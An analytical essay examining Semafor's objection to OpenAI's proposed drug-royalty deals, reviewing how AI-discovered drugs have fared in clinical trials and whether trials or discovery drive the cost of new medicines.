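# Semafor's case against OpenAI's drug royalties proposal

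## OpenAI's royalty idea and Semafor's objection

In January and February 2026, two executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested that the company might cover the cost of a drug developer's use of its models in return for a percentage of the sales of any resulting medicine. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, raised the idea first, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, took it up on 3 February. The next day Reed Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, dismissed it in a short article, *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*. He mainly argued that medicine already has plenty of candidate drugs and is held back by the need to test them in people, which AI does little to help with.

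### How a drug reaches the market, and what a royalty is

A new drug usually starts with a target, the protein or other part of the body that the drug should act on. Researchers look for molecules that affect the target, alter the promising ones, and test them in cells and animals until they settle on a drug candidate, a molecule they think is worth trying in people. Human trials then have three phases. Phase 1 is small and mainly establishes safety and dose. Phase 2 gives the first evidence that the drug works in patients. Phase 3 is a large test to confirm the effect, and regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, rely heavily on its results when deciding whether the company may sell the drug. Getting from research to approval often takes 12 to 15 years in the US, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). "AI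 drug discovery" mostly means the work before phase 1, which is picking the target and finding or designing the molecule.

A royalty is a percentage of a drug's sales paid to a party that contributed to the drug. The contribution can be cash. For example, Royalty Pharma, a company that buys royalty rights, agreed to pay AstraZeneca $100 million upfront for 3% of the worldwide sales of Zoryve, an approved skin treatment that another firm markets. If Zoryve sold $500 million a year, Royalty Pharma would collect $15 million a year and need between six and seven years to get its money back.

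Royalty Pharma bought in when Zoryve was already on sale, so it took no risk that the drug would fail its trials. Royalty buyers often invest late. In one common arrangement, a company sells investors a share of its own future sales. The law firm Covington (2026) describes this arrangement as open to companies that have completed their pivotal trials, which supply the data for approval. OpenAI would contribute much earlier, possibly before anyone had a molecule to test.

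### What Friar, Weil and Altman said

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's website dated 18 January, mentions drugs only in passing. Much of it is about money and computing power. Friar wrote that between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualized revenue from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She listed the ways the company already charged (subscriptions, fees by usage, and more recently commerce and advertising) and grouped them under one principle, that "our business model should scale with the value intelligence delivers." She expected new arrangements in scientific research, drug discovery, energy and financial modeling: "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created."

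She didn't define any of the three terms. Licensing ordinarily means selling permission to use something. An IP-based agreement would tie payment to intellectual property such as a patent, and outcome-based pricing means charging only when the AI achieves an agreed result. A royalty on a drug's sales could fall under any of them. The sentence is also unclear about who would do the sharing, and this ambiguity soon caused trouble.

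Friar was more concrete on OpenAI's own podcast. StationLM's *State of the AI Industry* (2026) transcribes the episode and dates it to 19 January. As a longer-term possibility, she imagined OpenAI licensing its technology to a drug developer. If the developer had a breakthrough and the drug sold well, OpenAI would get "a license portion of all its sales." She liked this because it would give OpenAI and its customer the same interest in the drug's success. She also said she wanted more "strategic options that allow me to keep paying for the compute."

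On 21 January she used the phrase "value sharing" on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026), she asked what would happen if OpenAI took "a license down the line to the drug that is discovered" and treated that "as a way to pay for it". She had not said on the podcast whether the customer would also pay the usual fees, but at Davos she described the share of the drug as all or part of the payment.

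Friar's wording was loose, because a company that takes a license to a drug normally gets the right to develop or sell it and pays the royalty. She presumably meant that OpenAI would get a cut of sales, as she had described two days earlier. The Information, a technology news site whose founder moderated the panel, took her to mean a profit-sharing stake and ran the story under the headline "OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries". Friar had asked a "what if" question, but the headline presented it as a plan that could apply to any customer.

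Some people took the idea to cover anyone who discovered something with ChatGPT's help. Kevin Weil, then vice president of OpenAI for Science, the company's research-acceleration group, answered them on X. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said Friar had been referring to large organizations' interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships. OpenAI was open to the idea, he wrote, but "that's not something we're doing today". Any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company and "not something that would impact individual users".

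Altman gave the fullest version of the idea on 3 February, at Cisco's AI Summit in San Francisco, while listing ways for OpenAI to make money. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman on the Biggest Capability Overhang in AI History* (2026), a summary of the talk, presents drug royalties as the most speculative option on a list that also includes subscriptions, coding tools, business services and advertising. He had in mind a case where OpenAI spent billions of dollars on inference, meaning running an already trained model, to cure a disease. Briefly's *OpenAI CEO outlines AI revenue opportunities*, which condenses a report by the trade outlet Mobile World Live, quotes him as saying that OpenAI might explore deals "where we pay for that cost in partnership with the drug company", and would then "kind of get some royalty on it".

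Altman hedged the idea. "This is not something we're doing now," he said, and Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) adds that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. OpenAI announced a partnership with the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk in April, but neither company replied when The Daily Upside asked whether it included a share of sales, according to *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reports that Altman also limited the idea to work too expensive for customers to fund alone. He promised that ordinary customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface would keep what they developed, according to UNN's *OpenAI plans to invest in AI-driven drug development in exchange for royalties* (2026).

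He considered it because of the cost. In the remarks that PYMNTS quotes, he expected AI-driven research at the frontier to need so much money that OpenAI might sometimes invest in it. Weil has made a related point about scientists. A profile published with Weil and Patel's *Enterprise & AI* (2026), a recorded talk between him and Cisco's president Jeetu Patel, quotes him as saying that researchers who could do remarkable things with more computing power often have "the least ability to pay". That description seems to fit a small biotech company better than Pfizer.

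### Albergotti's argument, step by step

Albergotti accepts that biotech companies do innovative things with AI, and that a model can turn out plenty of candidates that probably won't be toxic. He gives no figures. His argument runs as follows:

1. In phase 1 trials, AI-created drugs generally do better than drugs from traditional methods.
2. They are still no likelier to win FDA approval.
3. So drug discovery is not the bottleneck in medicine. Trials are: they cost more and more, and fewer drugs succeed in them.
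4. The models that propose candidates are very inaccurate, largely because the data behind them are sparse and incomplete. Biologists still can't explain why cells and proteins behave as they do.
5. AI could also help to run trials and make them cheaper, but the gains would be marginal, not exponential.
6. Offering a drug company free AI for a share of its revenue is therefore rather like offering the novelist Stephen King free Microsoft Word for a share of his next book.

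If AI-created drugs pass phase 1 more often but reach approval no more often, as premises 1 and 2 hold, they must fail more often in between, though Albergotti doesn't say so. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 100 traditional candidates pass phase 1 and 10 win approval, while 80 of 100 AI-created candidates pass phase 1 and 10 win approval. The AI-created group then sends 30 more drugs into the later, larger trials and produces no additional approvals. On these premises, AI would make the expensive part of drug development less efficient, which is a stronger claim than the one Albergotti makes. He cites no evidence for either premise, and both would need to be checked against the trial record of AI-discovered drugs.

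The third premise is a new claim, although he introduces it with "In other words", as if it restated the second. A high failure rate for AI-created drugs in phases 2 and 3 would fit at least two explanations. One is that trials are slow, costly and unreliable whichever drugs they test. Another is that the drugs are safe and reach their target, but it is the wrong target, so patients don't improve. In that case the mistake happened during discovery, and the trial only revealed it.

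Eroom's law, which Albergotti cites here, doesn't settle the question. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that computer chips get steadily more powerful for their price. In its usual form, Eroom's law is that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted research dollar halved about every nine years from 1950. Covington describes the same trend as development costs doubling every nine years over a 60-year period. Albergotti applies the law to trials alone, but it also counts spending on laboratory work. Axios uses the name for a different idea, that science slows down because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything.

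Premise 4 is hard to reconcile with premise 3. If inaccurate models are the reason AI-created drugs don't win approval more often, then more accurate models would raise the approval rate, and discovery is at least part of the bottleneck. But if trials are the bottleneck regardless of the quality of the candidates, the models' accuracy hardly matters. Albergotti could reply that either way, the AI of February 2026 did little to improve a drug's chances, which may be enough of an objection to a deal signed that month. But Altman was talking about something OpenAI might do later, with later models, so it matters a good deal which explanation is right.

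The odds of approval are also the argument's only measure of AI's value. A tool that left those odds unchanged but produced equally good candidates sooner, or for less money, would still be worth paying for. According to Axios, OpenAI believes AI can provide this kind of benefit, compressing experiments from months to days when combined with automated laboratories. Premise 3 weakens this point, because faster discovery matters less if trials take up most of the 12 to 15 years, but the time saved would still have some value.

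### Free software, or a very large computing bill

Albergotti describes the proposal as giving OpenAI's software to biotech companies free, in exchange for royalties on "any drugs they might develop". This is a reasonable summary of what Friar said at Davos, where she talked about a share of the drug as a way to pay for the AI. It fits Altman's version poorly, because he was talking about partnerships that did not yet exist, with computing costs in the billions, and a royalty on what they produced. Albergotti quotes Altman under the heading "Room for Disagreement", including the words "not something we're doing now" and the remark about being an investor, but doesn't answer him.

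The two versions differ greatly in scale. Friar told the Davos panel that OpenAI's price for a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) had fallen from about $33 to nine cents, though the lower price is for one of its small models. At nine cents, a billion dollars buys roughly 11 quadrillion tokens. No company needs a partner to afford everyday use at that price. The comparison with a word processor is fair for such use, because King can buy his own copy of Word. But most biotech companies couldn't afford a research program that used billions of dollars of computing on larger, more expensive models. Altman gave no example of such a program. It is also unclear whether drug discovery can make good use of that much computing, a weakness in his version that Albergotti doesn't pursue.

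Albergotti's argument also assumes that a drug company gives up a share of its sales only to someone who makes the drug much more likely to succeed. Without that assumption, the first five premises, which are about how much AI helps to make a medicine, don't establish the conclusion that companies would not sign ("Not going to happen"). The Zoryve deal is a counterexample. Royalty Pharma did nothing for the science of that drug, and it got 3% of sales because it put up $100 million. If OpenAI mainly contributes capital, in the form of computing that a drug company would otherwise have to buy, a company short of cash might accept a small royalty even if it thought the AI only moderately useful.

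The assumption can also fail in the other direction. A company that thought the AI extremely valuable, and could afford it, would have good reason to pay the ordinary fee and keep all of its sales. UNN notes that Google and Anthropic are competing with OpenAI in medicine, so a developer that disliked OpenAI's terms could look elsewhere. Albergotti ends by pointing to large deals that Pfizer, Sanofi and AstraZeneca have made with Chinese biotech firms that use AI for drug discovery, which he takes as a sign of vast appetite for the technology. Those drugmakers evidently think AI-assisted discovery is worth money, but their willingness to pay a software supplier with a share of a drug would depend on the percentage and on the size of the computing bill it replaces. Neither Altman nor Friar gave a figure for either.

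## How AI-discovered drugs have done in human trials

Albergotti's first two premises are that AI-created drugs do better in phase 1 but are no more likely to win approval. These resemble the findings of Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who published the first industry-wide count of AI-discovered drugs in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. Reviews and news reports still rely on their figures. In their count, AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 unusually often and phase 2 about as often as other drugs. This supports Albergotti's first premise but not the second, and Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that AI would nearly double a drug's chance of approval.

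### The 2024 count

Jayatunga and colleagues counted drugs from "AI-native" biotech companies, meaning firms built around AI. Lopes, Coletti and colleagues (2025) report in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* that the study screened more than 100 companies. According to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, a summary of the Jayatunga paper, 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered human trials since 2015, and about half of those in phases 1 and 2 were for cancer. The count may have missed drugs that large pharmaceutical companies discovered with their own AI.

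A molecule could qualify if AI had identified its target, designed the molecule, or found a new use for an existing drug (repurposing). Some molecules qualified in more than one way.

By December 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed phase 1 and 10 had completed phase 2. "Success" seems to have meant completing the phase and staying in development, because Jayatunga and colleagues attributed many of the failures to business decisions. On that definition, a good drug could count as a failure because its company ran out of money.

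| | Completed | Successful | Success rate | 95% interval | Usual rate for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 69–96% | about 40–65% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17–69% | about 30–40% |

The 95% interval is the range of underlying success rates that fit the results reasonably well, given how few drugs there were. For phase 1, the whole interval is above the usual rate. If AI-discovered drugs really passed phase 1 only 65% of the time, 21 or more of 24 would pass about once in 75 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. But the interval accounts only for luck, and the companies may have picked drugs that were likely to pass anyway.

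Ten drugs, of which four succeeded, are too few to tell us much about whether AI improves success rates in phase 2. If AI had raised the true rate to 50%, which would be a large improvement, there would still be a 38% chance of four or fewer successes. If AI had made no difference and the true rate was 29%, there would be a 32% chance of four or more, so the actual result is about equally consistent with both possibilities.

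I chose 29% because PitchBook, an investment data company, used it as the industry average when it looked at the same ten drugs. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, PitchBook concluded that AI-native companies were ahead in phase 2 as well. Jayatunga and colleagues instead compared 40% with a usual rate of 30–40% and concluded that the two rates were level.

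A fair benchmark success rate for AI-discovered drugs is probably lower than the average for all drugs, because about half of them are cancer drugs, which fail more often than most. The failure rates for 2017 to 2025 in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) work out to success rates for cancer drugs of 35% in phase 1 and 21% in phase 2.

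### From phase 1 to approval

Jayatunga and colleagues estimated the likelihood of approval by multiplying AI-discovered drugs' success rates in phases 1 and 2 by the historical rate for phase 3, where AI-discovered drugs had little or no record. The likelihood rose from 5–10% to 9–18%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). The starting range is reasonable, since *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules, puts the figure for all drugs at about 7.9%.

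The table below shows the calculation for 1,000 drugs entering phase 1, using round figures. Among traditional drugs, 50% pass phase 1, 35% of those pass phase 2, and half of those that reach phase 3 win approval. AI-discovered drugs pass phase 1 at the observed rate of 87.5%.

| | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Win approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional drugs | 500 | 175 | 88 |
| AI-discovered drugs with ordinary success rates after phase 1 | 875 | 306 | 153 |
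| AI-discovered drugs if Albergotti's second premise is true | 875 | 175 | 88 |

If AI-discovered drugs succeed at ordinary rates after phase 1, they still win about 75% more approvals, because more of them reach phase 2. An average phase 2 result is therefore compatible with a higher likelihood of approval. In this example, their phase 2 success rate would have to fall from 35% to 20% for their overall approval rate to match that of other drugs. In July 2026 the trade publication PharmaVoice reported that the phase 1 advantage "might not last in phase 2", which a reader could easily take to mean that AI-discovered drugs are no more likely to be approved than others. Albergotti may have made this mistake, though he doesn't explain how he reached his second premise.

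The 2024 count doesn't rule out a 20% success rate in phase 2, which would produce four or more successes out of ten about 12% of the time. But nothing in the count suggests a rate that low, and Albergotti presents his premise as a fact. The better guess from these figures is that AI somewhat raises the likelihood of approval, although nobody has yet observed the increase.

He might instead have meant that no AI-discovered drug had been through the whole process. That is still true. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) finds that no drug discovered or designed by AI has full FDA approval. But this is weak evidence about such drugs' odds of success, because most of them entered trials too recently to have finished. Human trials alone take a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, and the number of AI-discovered molecules in trials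 was growing by more than 60% a year up to 2023.

Jayatunga and colleagues, by contrast, overstated their result when they called it "almost a doubling of pharmaceutical R&D productivity". In the table's second row, each approval still takes five to six phase 2 trials, the same as for traditional drugs. A developer saves money by having fewer phase 1 failures to replace, but phase 1 is the cheapest of the three phases.

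### Newer counts

The most useful newer evidence comes from IQVIA, a company that sells health data and runs trials for drugmakers. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years for AI-enabled programs at small biotech companies. He calls this a substantial advantage over programs without AI at companies of the same type and size. This comparison is fairer than the one by Jayatunga and colleagues, who compared young biotech companies with the whole industry.

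Roland also considers whether AI merely gets drugs through phase 1 that fail later, as Albergotti's two premises together imply. If so, AI-enabled programs should have had lower phase 2 success rates than their peers, but IQVIA found the rates were about equal. The group was small, and too few drugs had gone through phase 3 to analyze, so a later shortfall is still possible. Even so, IQVIA's comparison, published three months after Albergotti's article, counts against his second premise.

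Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented a second count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy that advises life-science companies on AI, the count included 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies in human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1, and only eight had completed phase 2. A drug that is still in a trial hasn't failed, so these figures aren't success rates.

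*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review, reports that AI-discovered compounds move through clinical development at rates similar to those of traditional ones, and that AI's main benefit may be faster work before trials begin. It cautions that too few AI-designed drugs have finished development for firm conclusions.

### Better molecules or easier problems

AI-discovered drugs may do well in phase 1 because AI designs better molecules. Phase 1 largely tests the molecule, since a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and clears it depend heavily on its chemistry. Phase 2 is more a test of whether acting on the drug's target treats the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, interprets the results to mean that AI has become good at making molecules with good chemical properties but can't yet tell which targets matter in a disease. This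 would explain a high success rate in phase 1 and an ordinary one in phase 2.

Another explanation is that AI companies have picked easier problems. Singhera and colleagues cite a similar objection from Bender and colleagues, who argue that established biology and safer chemistry could explain the phase 1 results. If other companies have already tested drugs against a target, a newcomer with or without AI knows which side effects to expect and which kinds of molecule tend to work.

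Some evidence suggests that AI companies do choose familiar targets. BCG's earlier analysis, *AI Drug Discovery*, found that more than 60% of the targets these companies had disclosed were enzymes such as kinases, which drugmakers know well. But detailed information was available for only about a quarter of the programs. Roland likewise notes that the largest group in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, while a smaller group used it to find the target.

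If Bender and colleagues are right, the phase 2 results look worse for AI. Drugs against targets that have already produced a working drug are also more likely to succeed in phase 2, so companies that favor such targets should beat the average there, and only matching it would be disappointing. Comparing drugs discovered with and without AI against the same targets would help separate the two explanations, but neither Jayatunga and colleagues' benchmark nor the comparison Roland describes matches drugs by target.

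Repurposed drugs may also have raised the 2024 figures. Many of them have already been through safety tests in people, which makes phase 1 easier to pass. They dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and fell to around 15% of it by 2023. The 24 drugs that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 would tend to be older ones, so repurposed drugs could well make up more than 15% of them.

Company size could also inflate the success rate of AI-native companies relative to an industry average. A large drugmaker can drop a mediocre candidate after phase 1 and move on to another, while a start-up with only one or two drugs has a strong incentive to continue. Company size is less likely to explain IQVIA's result, because that analysis compared companies of similar size.

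If AI-discovered drugs have succeeded in trials mostly because they act on familiar targets, a biotech company that OpenAI might ask for a royalty could choose such a target itself and keep all of its sales revenue.

### Which drugs count as AI-discovered

"AI-discovered" has no official definition. The FDA's approval records don't show whether a company used AI, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, doesn't label such drugs. IntuitionLabs counts a drug as AI-discovered if its developer credits AI with a substantial role in finding the target or designing the molecule. This leaves the decision largely to companies that have a commercial interest in the label.

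According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, Jayatunga and colleagues' count includes drugs ranging from those where AI helped identify an early version of the molecule to those where it drove the whole discovery process. Much of the data on outcomes also came from the companies. A company can decide afterwards how much credit to give its AI, and it has more reason to credit it when a drug succeeds.

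The totals vary a lot as a result. IntuitionLabs cites an industry tracker's estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programs in early 2026, while Haque and colleagues found 117. Jayatunga and colleagues found ten drugs that had completed phase 2 by the end of 2023, but Haque and colleagues found eight in 2026. That total can't fall over time, so the two teams must have used different criteria.

REC-4881, from the Utah company Recursion, shows how broad the category of AI-discovered drugs can be. Recursion's AI identified the drug's mechanism as a promising treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel. If the drug succeeds, AI will deserve credit for choosing the disease but not for designing the molecule, which Recursion licensed from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda. PharmaVoice reports a median 43% reduction in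 the growths after about three months of treatment.

*Computer-aided drug discovery*, a 2026 review, stresses that even AI-designed molecules reached trials only after extensive chemistry and laboratory testing. It warns against treating lists of such drugs as evidence that AI improves success rates.

### Results for individual drugs

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can both choose a drug's target and design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. The company's AI picked an enzyme called TNIK, which researchers had previously studied mainly as a cancer target, and then helped design a molecule to block it.

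In a phase 2a trial, researchers at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug. The trial mainly tested safety, and Insilico Medicine (2025) reported that side effects were about equally common in every group. As a secondary measure of lung function, the researchers tracked forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

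Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, gives 95% intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from these figures puts the drug's advantage at about 119 mL, with an interval from about −10 to 250 mL. The result is promising, but the trial was too small to rule out that the drug has no effect on lung function. The comparison also uses the best of three doses, which tends to overstate a drug's benefit. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said larger studies would need to confirm the findings.

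Insilico registered a phase 3 trial in July 2026. IntuitionLabs reports that it is meant to start at the end of August, enroll about 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. Even on that schedule, the trial can't produce full results before the second half of 2027.

Recursion dropped its drug REC-994 in May 2025, along with two others, despite an encouraging phase 2 result. The drug was for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. According to IntuitionLabs, the clusters shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes the decision to drop the drug as part of a cost-cutting effort after Recursion's merger with a rival, Exscientia. The drug's results were also a reason. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of clinical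 failures, says the drug had shown limited efficacy, and a commentary in ProMarket says the early sign of benefit didn't hold up.

VRG50635 failed earlier, in a phase 1b trial. Verge Genomics had used its AI platform to discover the drug as a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In the trial, the company measured neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood, and expected the level to fall. IntuitionLabs reports that it rose, and that the drug missed its main efficacy goal. Verge has since shifted from developing its own drugs to partnerships built around its AI.

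BEN-2293, a skin treatment for eczema from the British company BenevolentAI, is an even clearer case of a safe drug that didn't work. In a 28-day phase 2a trial with 91 adults, it met its safety goal but missed its goals for both itch and inflammation. Failures like these fit the view that AI has improved molecules more than the choice of targets. They also count against Albergotti's third premise, that the bottleneck is trials, not discovery.

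AI-designed molecules aren't always safe. In August 2025, Schrödinger, a US company that makes software for designing molecules, stopped a phase 1 trial of its cancer drug SGR-2921 after two treatment-related deaths.

Schrödinger's software also helped produce zasocitinib, the drug closest to approval. Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Takeda bought the drug in a deal that also brought Schrödinger money. Zasocitinib succeeded in phase 3 trials and then beat Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027.

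Sotyktu also blocks TYK2, so AI wasn't needed to identify the target as worth pursuing. To that extent, zasocitinib fits Bender and colleagues' objection. But it outperformed Sotyktu, which suggests that a better molecule can help patients more even when the target is the same. The idea that phase 1 tests the molecule and phase 2 tests the target is therefore too simple, and software that only improves the chemistry could still raise a drug's chances in later trials.

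If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, it would be the first approved AI-discovered drug only under a broad definition of AI. Schrödinger's methods rely heavily on simulating the physics of how molecules bind to their targets, which some people would call computational chemistry rather than AI. By that narrower definition, the FDA would still have approved no AI-discovered drugs.

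## Whether trials, not discovery, hold back new medicines

Albergotti's third premise is that the bottleneck in medicine is trials, not drug discovery. He calls the problem Eroom's law and describes it as rising trial costs and falling success rates. The premise is mostly right if "discovery" means producing molecules. But discovery also includes choosing what the molecules should act on, and bad choices at that stage are a large part of why trials are so expensive.

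### What Eroom's law measures

Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist who became a drug-industry analyst, coined the term "Eroom's law" with colleagues in 2012. They divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved by the drug and biotech industries' spending on research and development, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. That ratio halved every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall, which is the figure Scannell gives in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

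The FDA kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, so the ratio fell because spending grew. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether trials, laboratory work or abandoned projects are to blame.

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, which Lubroth summarizes in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*:

- "Better than the Beatles": a new drug has to beat a growing stock of good older ones, most of them now cheap. This also pushes companies toward diseases that are harder to treat.
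- The "cautious regulator": since 1962, each drug scandal has led regulators to ask for more evidence, and they rarely relax the rules afterwards.
- "Throw money at it": companies responded to problems by adding staff and budget, because returns had always been good.
- "Basic research brute-force bias": companies overestimated how much molecular biology, and automated screening of huge numbers of compounds, would improve a molecule's chances in people.

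Of the proposed causes, only the "cautious regulator" problem is mainly about trials. The "Beatles" problem affects both trials and the choice of disease, and the "brute-force bias" is a mistake in discovery. Albergotti cites the law as evidence that discovery isn't the bottleneck, but the paper that introduced the law attributes it partly to problems in discovery.

Semafor could have made better use of the decline in new drugs per dollar, because discovery tools improved enormously during it. OpenAI's policy paper *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) lists an 800-fold improvement in combinatorial chemistry (making many related compounds at once) and a billion-fold improvement in DNA sequencing. If a shortage of molecules had been holding medicine back, these gains should have produced more drugs per dollar. They didn't, which is a good historical reason to doubt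 that an AI that produces still more molecules would change much.

### Are trials getting costlier and less successful?

Albergotti is probably right about costs. According to OpenAI's paper, the average length of clinical development rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018. *Clinical trials are becoming more complex* (Markey, Howitt and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to extract features from more than 16,000 trials, such as the number of outcomes measured and the number of entry criteria, and combined them into a complexity score. Higher scores correlated with longer trials. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so its paperwork isn't the cause of the delay.

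He is on weaker ground with success rates. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected 60 estimates of how often drugs fail between phase 1 and approval, from 25 publications. Their averages for each decade work out as follows:

| Decade | Share of drugs entering phase 1 that won approval |
| --- | --- |
| 1960s (from 1963) | 10.3% |
| 1970s | 19.2% |
| 1980s | 20.5% |
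| 1990s | 11.9% |
| 2000s | 9.3% |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 9.2% |

These are rough numbers. The averages give a study of 58 drugs the same weight as a study of 21,143, and the figures for the early decades come mostly from surveys of companies. Several of the researchers work for organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and a high failure rate supports their case. But the recent figures are consistent with other sources. *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science* cites a likelihood of approval of 9.6% for 2006–2015, and the 7.9% in OpenAI's paper comes from a study of 2011–2020.

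On these figures, the success rate halved between the 1980s and the 2000s and has fallen only slightly since, if at all, so "going down" was a fairer description in 2000 than it is now. Roland describes industry-wide rates in 2025 as unchanged from the year before.

Falling success rates can't explain much of Eroom's law either. About one drug in ten succeeded in both the 1960s and the 2010s, yet approvals per dollar fell about 32-fold (five halvings) between the mid-1960s and 2010. If the success rate was the same at both ends of that period, almost all of the fall came from companies spending more on each drug that entered trials. This supports the cost half of Albergotti's summary, although some of the extra money went to laboratories rather than trials.

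### What has happened since 2010

The law also stopped holding about 15 years before Albergotti cited it. OpenAI makes the same mistake when it writes, in the present tense, that development costs double roughly every nine years. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010. His earlier essay cited a 2020 analysis by Ringel and colleagues and described a modest upturn, with annual approvals roughly doubling. But the newer drugs each treat fewer patients, partly because more of them are for rare diseases.

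IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) combines success rates, trial complexity and trial duration into one index of productivity, which rose in 2024 because more drugs passed phase 3. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gain hadn't lasted. Trials took longer in 2025, and the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide that year, 30 of them only in China. The institute forecasts 70 to 80 a year over the next five years, but it uses historical success rates and so assumes that AI won't change them.

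Why the decline stopped in 2010 bears on Albergotti's premise. Scannell, following Ringel and colleagues, thinks genetics was a large part of the reason. Researchers can now identify patients whose disease has a simple genetic cause, and for those diseases they can build laboratory tests that predict fairly well what will happen in people. If Scannell is right, better decisions in discovery helped to end 60 years of decline. Genetics may not be the whole explanation, because trials in rare diseases also tend to be small.

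### What an approved drug costs

Published estimates of the cost of a new drug are hard to compare because they don't all count the same things. Singhera and colleagues cite three figures for cancer drugs, all from the same study:

| What the figure includes | Cost per approved cancer drug |
| --- | --- |
| Development of the approved drug alone | $85 million |
| The same, plus drugs that failed | $595 million |
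| The same, plus the cost of capital | $1.2 billion |

The cost of capital is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. If they expect 10% a year, $100 million spent seven years before approval has to bring in about $195 million to be worthwhile, which is close to the doubling in the last row of the table.

*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* contrasts an older estimate of development cost, $2.6 billion for drugs in general, with a newer one of $879 million based on data from 2000 to 2018. Both include failures and the cost of capital, so the difference comes from the drugs sampled and from assumptions whose effects multiply. If a company spends $600 million per approved drug, on average seven years before approval, the total is $844 million when investors expect 5% a year, $1.17 billion at 10%, and $1.6 billion at 15%. A higher assumed failure rate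 raises the total in the same way. Singhera and colleagues cite a 2011 review in which published estimates differed ninefold.

Discovery looks cheap next to any of these totals. In a commentary for ProMarket, Santoro (2026) notes that Insilico reported spending about $2.6 million to get from choosing a target to a finished drug candidate. Around 13 candidates enter trials for every one that wins approval, so at that price the candidates behind one approved drug would cost about $33 million. This somewhat understates the cost of discovery, because it leaves out projects that never produce a candidate. Discovery also comes first, so the money spent on it is tied up longest before any return. With a 10% annual cost of capital, a dollar spent 13 years before approval amounts to $3.45 by the time the drug is approved. Even so, most of the cost of a new drug would remain if AI made discovery free.

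### Most of the trial money goes on failures

The cancer figures give a reason to doubt that trials, rather than discovery, hold back new medicines. Only a seventh of the $595 million goes to developing the successful drug, and the rest goes to drugs that failed. If trials are expensive mainly because most drugs fail in them, a company could save a great deal by testing better drugs.

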